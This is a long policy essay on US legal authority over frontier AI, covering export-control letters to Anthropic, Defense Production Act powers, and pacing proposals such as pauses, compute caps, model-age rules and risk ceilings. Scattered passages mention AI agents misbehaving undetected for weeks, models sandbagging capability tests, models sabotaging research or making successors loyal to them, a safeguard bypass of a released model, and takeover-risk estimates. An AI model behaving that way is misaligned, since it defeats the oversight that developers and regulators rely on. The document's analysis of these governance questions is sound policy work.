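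The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules, requires most agencies to justify issuing an interim final rule without first taking public comment. They can claim "good cause" if comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts review these claims. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down an interim rule in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* because the agency's only reason for urgency was one engine maker's difficulty meeting a pollution standard. But in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government require COVID-19 vaccination at federally funded health facilities without prior comment, because the virus was spreading and winter was coming.

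The 1946 law also exempts rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function". An agency can't claim this exemption just because a rule affects foreigners. When the first Trump administration claimed it for a 2018 asylum rule, a federal appeals court wanted evidence that public debate would have harmed relations with other countries.

BIS needs neither exception because the 2018 Act exempts it from the usual duty to take comments first, as the bureau notes in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The same provision also bars the ordinary way of challenging an agency in court. A company can still argue that BIS has exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. The first argument has become easier to win since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

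These rules vary in how long they last. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, extended the controls in October 2023 and then corrected them with another interim rule, as described in its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. Four years after they were introduced, the controls are still in force. A September 2025 interim rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies was in effect for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it during a trade truce with China. BIS has now extended that suspension to January 2027.

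### Two interim rules on AI chips

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, an interim final rule, in its last week in office. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and put the weights of some AI models on the control list for the first time. Companies had 120 days to comply, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

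But the administration did not formally withdraw the rule for another eighteen months. Exporters could not tell which parts were still in force, since the rule had also restated some older requirements. BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 to confirm that a 2023 requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring explained in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

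The formal withdrawal came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies can't freely buy the best US chips, but they had been able to rent time on them in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to a company with its headquarters, or its parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

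Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, the chip used for many of the models of 2023 and 2024, scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 of them. At the 16-bit precision common in training, that many H100s would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers amounts of computing power far below those used in frontier training, and it will also affect Chinese companies that rent chips only to run models they already have.

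BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't get around the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. A data centre that takes on a Chinese customer after receiving its chips may also need a licence. Systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts are exempt.

| | AI diffusion rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | 13 January 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
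| Deadline to comply | 15 May 2025 | At once, but 17 February 2027 for data centres already serving the companies covered |
| Comments accepted until | 15 May 2025 | 19 January 2027 |
| Chip shipments that need a new licence | Worldwide, on terms that vary by country | To data centres serving the companies covered, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-owned companies |
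| Model weights | Added to the control list | Removed from the list |
| What became of it | Never enforced, then rescinded | In force |

The remote-access rule has a stronger legal basis than its name suggests. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mostly avoids this question by attaching the licence to the chips, which BIS has controlled for years. Its legal basis is weaker for data centres that received their chips lawfully and later changed customers, because BIS must then treat a change of use as a transfer.

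Neither rule limits what a US company may train in the United States.

### Letters to a single company

BIS can act faster still by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a particular export and takes effect at once. The government doesn't publish these letters. In August 2022 it used them to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, six weeks before it issued a public rule. Such letters usually concern sales to particular buyers and often come before a wider public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

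On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a much broader letter. It covered Claude Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic would need a licence to export either model anywhere or to give access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg News (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

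The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. The immediate cause was a report, apparently from Amazon, that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Someone close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved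 it before its release. If so, taking part in voluntary testing did little to protect the company.

The controls lasted 18 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic failed to do so. The government had used a private letter to obtain, within three weeks, commitments about future models that no statute requires.

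### Whether the letter was lawful

No court decided whether the directive was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive went beyond the government's powers under the 2018 Act. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned.

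The letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets Commerce set "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. It applies to technologies the government has identified through a process that includes public comment, and nobody has pointed to such a process for these models. The second concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for worrying about those users but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner.

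A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. Weights are the easiest to classify as an export, but ordinary users never receive them. An answer might qualify if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for a cyberattack. That would be a stronger justification for blocking certain answers than for blocking every foreigner from using the model.

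Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for controlling access, which is that a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers. This is called distillation, and it means access might eventually give away the technology. The essay replies that BIS already faces a similar risk with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from the version a computer runs to the source code that programmers write, yet BIS doesn't treat giving a foreign national in the United States the running version as an export. And in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't provide that power.

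The letter was probably lawful in keeping foreign nationals away from the weights, but probably unlawful as a ban on ordinary use. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the department was making major policy through private letters to companies. Kessler said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409, and the events of June gave them reason to believe him.

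### Whether the government could order a company to stop training

The AI Futures Project has written that the government "could already require US companies to pace frontier AI development today". Export controls would do this only indirectly, because they can't stop US citizens from training a model on chips in Texas. But BIS could bar foreign nationals, except permanent residents, from accessing the weights of a model in training, even one that the company never plans to release. Frontier companies employ many researchers in this group, so the work would slow down. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could also shut out the people best placed to fix a safety problem.

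The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a poor basis for an order to stop AI training. A president could cite the theft of model weights by a foreign government as the foreign threat the law requires, and foreign investors in an AI company as the required foreign interest in its property. Both claims would be partly true. But a risk like the one OpenAI's agents posed to Hugging Face began inside an American company, and the order would mostly restrict Americans.

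The allocation power in the Defense Production Act comes closest. The Institute for Law & AI describes two ways to use it. The government could allocate chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements, or it could order companies that don't meet them to put other work first. The institute calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" reading and thinks a president is unlikely to try it.

The usual objection is that Congress wrote these laws to increase production and control trade, so using them to hold back a domestic industry reverses their purpose. A reader made this case in detail in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post. No statute mentions training runs or limits on capability, nobody has used these laws to control how fast a technology develops, and in the tariff case the Supreme Court counted the lack of precedent against the president. The reader also says a rule would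 need 12 to 24 months of public comment. That is wrong for both the Defense Production Act and export controls, which have their own faster procedures, but the rest of the argument is serious.

The best reply starts from the text of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate materials and facilities to whatever extent he thinks necessary for national defence. The government has used that power to forbid things, as in October 1950, when officials banned new buildings for amusement and recreation to save materials for the war effort. The tariff ruling can also be read more narrowly. The Court refused to find a power to tax in a law about regulating trade, and an order to stop training is not a tax. Only three justices joined the part of the opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine, though many accounts of the case stress it. Under that doctrine, the executive needs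 clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance.

The dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs, but they have applied it to domestic regulation, and a halt to training in American data centres looks domestic. A majority therefore seems likely to apply the doctrine against such an order. A pause would also leave chips idle, whereas the 1950 ban freed materials for military use. An indefinite limit on capabilities would probably fail, but the government would have a stronger case for an order that put the chips to other use. After a large cyberattack, for example, it could direct several companies to use a month of computing to find and repair flaws in power and water systems. This would slow their frontier training, and the order would still look like what Congress had in mind.

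Even an order with weak legal support could hold for a while, because companies tend to obey first and sue later. In February and March 2026 the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. One court refused to suspend the label immediately, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs in wartime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In late August, six months after the first designation, another judge found the measures illegal, as NPR reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim". A judge can suspend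 an order within days if the challenger looks likely to win, but a three-month pause in training could easily end before any court reached a final ruling.

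## Temporary limits on the speed of AI development

A government that orders companies to slow down has to specify what they must do less of and how inspectors would check that they have complied. Most calls for pacing don't specify either. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try pacing soon but complains that "no one knows what that means".

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which a group of forecasters drafted in about a week in August 2026, sets out four mechanisms for limiting the speed of AI development: a pause, fixed shares of compute for particular uses, a rule that only older models may help with AI research, and a limit on the risk each company runs. The group would begin with the pause, since it needs the least preparation, and replace it once regulators could run a more precise mechanism. It called the proposals tentative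 and has since revised some of them.

The forecasters mainly want to lengthen the transition from AI that can do all of a company's programming (the "Automated Coder") to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. In their worked example, this transition takes 18 months if companies work at full speed. Their median forecasts for when it will start range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down sharply before then, but all favour trying a moderate slowdown now to give regulators practice.

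### A pause that keeps the chips running

Under the pause, companies may use their compute only to run existing models for outside customers. They can't use it for training or experiments, and they must leave idle any chips that customers don't need. Companies keep their revenue, and compliance is fairly easy to audit because any sizeable computing task that doesn't serve a customer breaks the rule. The pause also covers internal models.

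A company that expects a pause could generate a large stock of training data beforehand, and its engineers could keep looking for more efficient methods during the pause. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studied 36 improvements in training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. But among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount needed doubled each year, so a limit should slow later ones more.

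New chips also keep arriving during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" for the capability that leading companies could quickly add if they were free to, and argues that a rapid catch-up follows only if the limit ends suddenly and progress can return to its old path. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, illustrates the possible size of this effect with a model that assumes a company's compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute. In the model, a company that stops research for the first 12 months of the transition and then returns to its usual share of compute finishes only about five months late, because it restarts with four times as many chips.

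Companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for research, which would make the catch-up after a pause smaller. A regulator could also let research restart at a lower level. After a year's pause, research would need an eighth of the company's compute, rather than half, to follow its original path. The pause would then delay research by the full 12 months, and the remaining chips could go to customers or to safety work.

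A more serious weakness is that the simple version also stops most safety research, which is usually what people want the extra time for. Some of that research needs a great deal of compute. The forecasters would like to exempt safety research, but an auditor would then have to distinguish it from other AI research, and the pause would lose its main attraction.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Some proposed pauses are designed to limit that danger. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes one company stopping its capabilities research, moving the staff to safety and products, and resuming if nobody follows. Forethought, a research organisation, has suggested that the United States commit in advance to a one-month pause once an expert panel finds that AI has begun to speed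 up technological progress drastically. The US could probably pause for a month without losing its lead, and governments could meet in that time, but scientists could not solve much. A reader of the proposal worried that the panel might make its finding too early, or that governments might neglect slower dangers while they waited for it.

### Fixed shares of compute

Another option lets research continue at a reduced rate. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

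This would be a very large change for a company like Anthropic. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports from the company's disclosures that at most 27–38% of its compute spending went to serving paying customers, and that safety took about 6% of research compute in one week of 2026. Anthropic would have to roughly double the customers' share, or more, and find buyers for the extra compute. It has said that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, but also that it may be left with unsuitable infrastructure if its needs change.

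The requirement to publish would spare auditors from having to classify research as safety or capabilities work. That is hard to judge from outside, because work that makes a model safer often makes it more useful as well, and a company knows much better than a regulator which of the two it is after. Auditors would instead check that the company had published its results and code. The company could still use the safety share for capabilities research, but it would then pay for the chips and give the benefits to all its competitors.

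The drawback is that researchers may avoid working on the company's real production systems if they have to reveal how those systems work. The forecasters would let auditors approve some redactions, for example of a model's architecture. They would also start the safety share at about 5%, so that little would go wrong if a company misused all of it, and raise it later.

Cheating on the customers' share looks easier. A company could sign up a friendly firm as a customer, have it use the model to produce and grade training data, and then buy the data. Or it could train on records of what its real customers did. The proposal forbids both, and embedded evaluators would check that the customer work was genuine and that none of the data came back into training. The forecasters think interviews with whistleblowers might be enough on their own if the penalties were harsh.

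The estimate assumes that a company spends 5% of its compute on capabilities research and that published safety research yields enough useful ideas to equal another 5%, for a total of 10%. Gan's equations start from a company that spends half its compute on capabilities research. Cutting that share to 10% stretches the transition from 18 months to about 28, and cutting it to 5%, with no contribution from safety research, would stretch it to about 33. Cutting the share to a fifth slows research less than fivefold because of the square root in the equations and because the company keeps acquiring chips.

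Most of the added time comes early, when models are less dangerous and less able to help with safety research, which the forecasters regard as a serious fault. In Gan's equations, the slowdown is also greatest early on. A company held to 10% starts at about 45% of the pace of an unrestricted company at the same level of capability, and reaches about 80% by the end. A regulator could tighten the shares as models improve, but would need a reliable measure of capability. The forecasters suggest something like Epoch AI's index, with some of the tests kept secret. A company might train its models to underperform on such tests. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

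The think tank IFP prefers a conditional version. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and companies would shift resources to serving customers or to safety work only after crossing a threshold. This disrupts companies less if the risks never materialize, but the threshold has to be set correctly.

A company could also do more safety research without slowing capabilities research. In Gan's model, it could take the extra compute from its customers, mostly near the start. This lowers the chance of catastrophe during the transition from 75% to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over the period. But Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project and fitted the productivity of safety research to the same group's judgements, so the result follows from those guesses and is not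 independent evidence for them.

### How auditors would follow the chips

The AI Futures Project returned to compute shares in November with a simpler rule, a cap on capabilities research, and a much more detailed account of how to check it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure:

1. The company logs every computing job, with the person or account that ran it, the chips and hours it used, and the code, data or model involved.
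2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The company converts different kinds of chips into a common unit and estimates how many stood idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
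4. An independent auditor verifies the figures.

In one illustration, a company at full speed puts 66% of its compute towards capabilities and 19% towards customers. After the reallocation, it puts 20% towards capabilities and 51% towards customers. Under the proposal, companies would publish the totals first in their safety frameworks and later in financial reports, where a false statement carries real liability.

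Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure would work against a company determined to cheat, and a binding cap would give every company a reason to cheat. They worry most that a company would run research on outside compute that never enters the log, or label capabilities work as something else. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than the 5% that the August proposal left for capabilities research, so a company could more than double that research without detection. A 15% cap is easier to defend. In the version on the project's blog, they estimate that such a cap would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of self-improvement) by about a year if it began in January 2027.

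Rules that don't mention compute need the same records because, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a company can evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The logs could also help officials identify which research jobs to pause in an emergency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that officials work with data-centre operators on ways to pause specific jobs.

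OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to build models with a perplexity below a certain score until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score usually means a better model. Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could manipulate the score. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They would accept a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme.

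### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

The August proposal's alternative to compute shares is to target recursive self-improvement directly. Companies could train any models they liked, but only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research.

A delay of this kind has more effect when AI is improving faster. If the help that the best model gives researchers doubles every year, a nine-month-old model provides about 60% as much help as the newest one. If the help doubles every three months, the older model provides only an eighth as much. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the age rule likewise allows faster progress than compute shares do early in the transition, and slower progress later, when the danger is greater. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly have less reason to object, since they would expect the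 rule to change little.

Another advantage of the rule is that a model would reach the public before its developer could use it for research, so outsiders might find its faults first. The rule also postpones the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or make its successor serve the older model's goals.

The auditor has the harder task of deciding whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful, but a company could mislabel other work to qualify for them. The forecasters would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to exploit.

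Amodei included a shorter version in his November essay. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, while still allowing mundane uses such as writing code to filter data. A company could evade the rule by improving its models in many small steps and arguing that none of the steps made them "significantly" more capable.

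*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's model to Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's recent measures. The table also includes the estimate for the 15% cap.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the transition | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
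| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Amodei's 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3½–5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The estimates for Anthropic's measures and for the 60–90-day wait are medians. Lifland calls the estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain, and they generously assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement, not only to big ones.

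In the model, the six-week delay sets progress back by only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and not its research. Its staff can keep running experiments, so the run starts later but with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the setback. Even so, the 14-day wait would slow progress several times as much if Anthropic applied it to every new AI model, though it sounds like the smaller concession. The six-week delay may still have been worthwhile for the security and alignment work.

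In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), who have modelled both, rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later. In August the group had advised regulators to choose one or the other.

### A ceiling on risk

The last of the four options limits risk directly, since slowing down is only a means of reducing it. Several independent assessors with employee-level access to each company would estimate the chance that its operations over a given future period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below a limit. The August proposal's example is a limit of 1% a month.

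This limit is less strict than it sounds, because the risk accumulates across companies and months. A company at the limit has a 99% chance of getting through any one month without a catastrophe. Three companies at the limit for 18 months make 54 company-months, and the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is 0.99^54, or about 58%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 42%.

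The forecasters chose 1% by working backwards. They supposed that a full-speed transition would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of takeover, that careful regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China, and that three companies would be at the frontier. A risk of 75% over 54 company-months is an average of about 2.5% each, so the ceiling requires companies to cut their monthly risk by roughly 60%. The forecasters offered these numbers for the sake of example and said they were highly uncertain about them. The total changes a great deal with the number of companies and the time they take:

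| Companies at the frontier | Length of transition | Total risk at 1% per company per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 17% |
| 3 | 18 months | 42% |
| 3 | 30 months | 60% |
| 6 | 18 months | 66% |

The example uses 18 months, the length of the transition at full speed, but a ceiling that worked would make companies slow down. If it added a year, as in the 30-month row, the same 1% would allow a total risk of 60%, and a regulator who wanted to hold the total at 40% would have to set the average at just under 0.6% a month. On the other hand, the calculation treats the three companies' risks as independent. If their models shared flaws, they would tend to fail together, and the total would be lower. The forecasters also note that early months should be safer than later ones, so the maximum for any single month would have to be above the average.

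For comparison, they cite the Federal Aviation Administration's limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure in this case could end human control of the future. They propose the 1% figure only because they doubt that companies could do much better during such rapid change.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to measure this risk. No AI takeover has happened, so assessors have no record of accidents to work from. METR reviewed the risks at several companies and gave no numerical estimates. Assessors might also disagree about what counts as a takeover. If they defined it as a billion deaths, it would be far too late to intervene by the time the definition was met. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own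 data centre, is harder to define. The companies would also press assessors to find their models safe.

The case for trying anyway is that a risk ceiling gives companies reasons to reduce risk that a speed limit does not. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, slowing down helps a little, but the company needs to withdraw the model and find out what went wrong, and a ceiling gives it a reason to do so. A ceiling also favours designs that are less efficient but easier to monitor, and it lets a company with strong evidence of safety move faster. In August the forecasters thought a well-run ceiling would be the best of their four options. They seem to have become less confident that anyone could run one well in the near future, because by the start of December they had published a post called *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

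Gan tests whether a government could promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay. In his model, some risk builds up every month a powerful AI system is in use, and some comes with each advance in capability. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases the first kind of risk and leaves the second unchanged. In this model, delay helps only if researchers use the time to learn how to make AI systems safer.

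By the end of the transition, a model without any new protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the pace Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgements, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its compute to safety, for a total of about 17 months. A deadline that allows 12 months of delay gives the company 30 months altogether. So if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

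A company can come fairly close to that minimum by spending all its compute on safety at first and then repeating the normal research path with its larger stock of chips. If safety research is just productive enough for this to work, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. A government that adopted a ceiling would have to decide in advance which promise to break if the research went badly.

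A risk ceiling would also be the easiest of the four options for a government to abuse. A limit on compute can apply equally to every frontier company, but an official who controlled the risk assessments could punish one company and favour another, and nobody could prove that the judgement was biased. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic gives a practical reason to worry about this. Under compute rules, a company could still bribe officials to overlook hidden research, but the records would make such corruption easier to catch.

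Amodei wants the government to have the power to block training and releases, with a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. That is a reason to publish the assessors' reasoning and let companies challenge it, though a ceiling that changes monthly leaves little time for challenges.

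### Whether rivals would catch up

If only American companies slow down, Chinese companies may overtake them. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months but thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if US development stopped. It expects catching up to take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies make much of their progress by distilling American models and using methods that American companies discovered, and they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

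This is the most important reply to the objection, and it is at least partly right. Chinese companies have far less compute to fall back on. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But copiers can still catch up with a leader that stops advancing, and a pause that devotes every chip to serving outside customers could give them more chances to query the leader's models. The one-year figure is also an estimate by advocates of slowing down.

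US companies cannot yet keep a determined foreign government from stealing their model weights, so a company that races ahead may give China a better model to steal. If it slowed down and spent the time on security, its real lead over China could grow.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) bases the case on hardware instead. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and one leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the US company's advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The company could therefore match its rival's pace with under a third of its compute and use the rest for customers, safety and security.

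A strict cap could eliminate that advantage. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a 15% cap would reduce a company's capabilities research to less than a quarter of its former level. A Chinese rival that kept devoting its usual share of compute to research would have slightly more research compute than the US leader. The United States would still start with a more capable model, and it could lift the cap if the gap narrowed too far. But officials would need to know how capable Chinese companies' models were, including unreleased ones.

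The lead also limits how long a country can slow down alone. Amodei's 60–90-day wait fits well within it. A 15% cap would cause a delay of about a year, which the AI Futures Project thinks is enough time for China to catch up. Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risks very small, and says little about needing other countries to achieve that. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, which no American measure could provide without an agreement with China.

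## Expiry dates, renewal and revocation

Whoever writes a temporary limit on AI development has to decide how it ends. An executive measure usually lasts until a president revokes it, as Trump did with Biden's reporting order after less than fifteen months. A statute can specify how it ends, in one of several ways.

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it, and renewal is much harder by statute than by presidential notice. A statute must pass both chambers of Congress and, in most cases, be signed by the president, while the other route requires little more than the notice itself. A scheduled review is weaker than a sunset clause because the measure continues even if legislators or officials fail to reconsider it by the required date.

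A trigger starts or stops a measure when a stated condition is met. Under federal law, a US state pays extra weeks of unemployment benefit when its unemployment rate passes a set level, and stops when the rate falls. This works because officials calculate the rate regularly by a published method. A law could limit AI development once a model reached a certain capability, but the company it limits often knows the most about the model. Triggers based on incidents depend on someone noticing them, and OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving for almost ten weeks before its leaders understood what was happening.

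A default rule settles what happens if the legislature or regulator misses a deadline. In 1984 Congress thought the Environmental Protection Agency was too slow to regulate hazardous waste, so it set a deadline for each group of wastes. If the agency had not issued treatment standards for a group by then, companies could no longer bury that waste untreated. The waste industry therefore needed the agency to finish, and the agency largely kept to the schedule. But a harsh default can also take effect. In 2011 Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts that few members wanted, to push a committee into agreeing on savings. The committee failed to agree, and the cuts began in March 2013.

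### Emergencies that last for decades

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop emergencies from lingering. A Senate committee had found four still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt declared over the banks in 1933, as Little recounts for History.com. The Act ended those four and made each new emergency expire after one year unless the president renewed it by publishing a notice.

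Half a century later there are far more than four. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counted 51 active emergencies on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. Trump extended it for a 48th year in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), saying that relations "have not yet normalized" and that agreements from 1981 were still being carried out.

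Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions, which a president may have good reasons to keep, but their renewal gets little attention. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) noted that the Congressional Record listed four renewals on 5 November, when the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds. Some emergencies have lapsed, apparently by oversight. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. A 2020 emergency over critical minerals seems to have run out, since the Center could find no notice that ended or continued it.

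The Act gave Congress two checks, and neither has worked well. It requires both chambers to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but neither held such a vote until 2019. It also originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled this out in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so Congress now effectively needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, as Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another*. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

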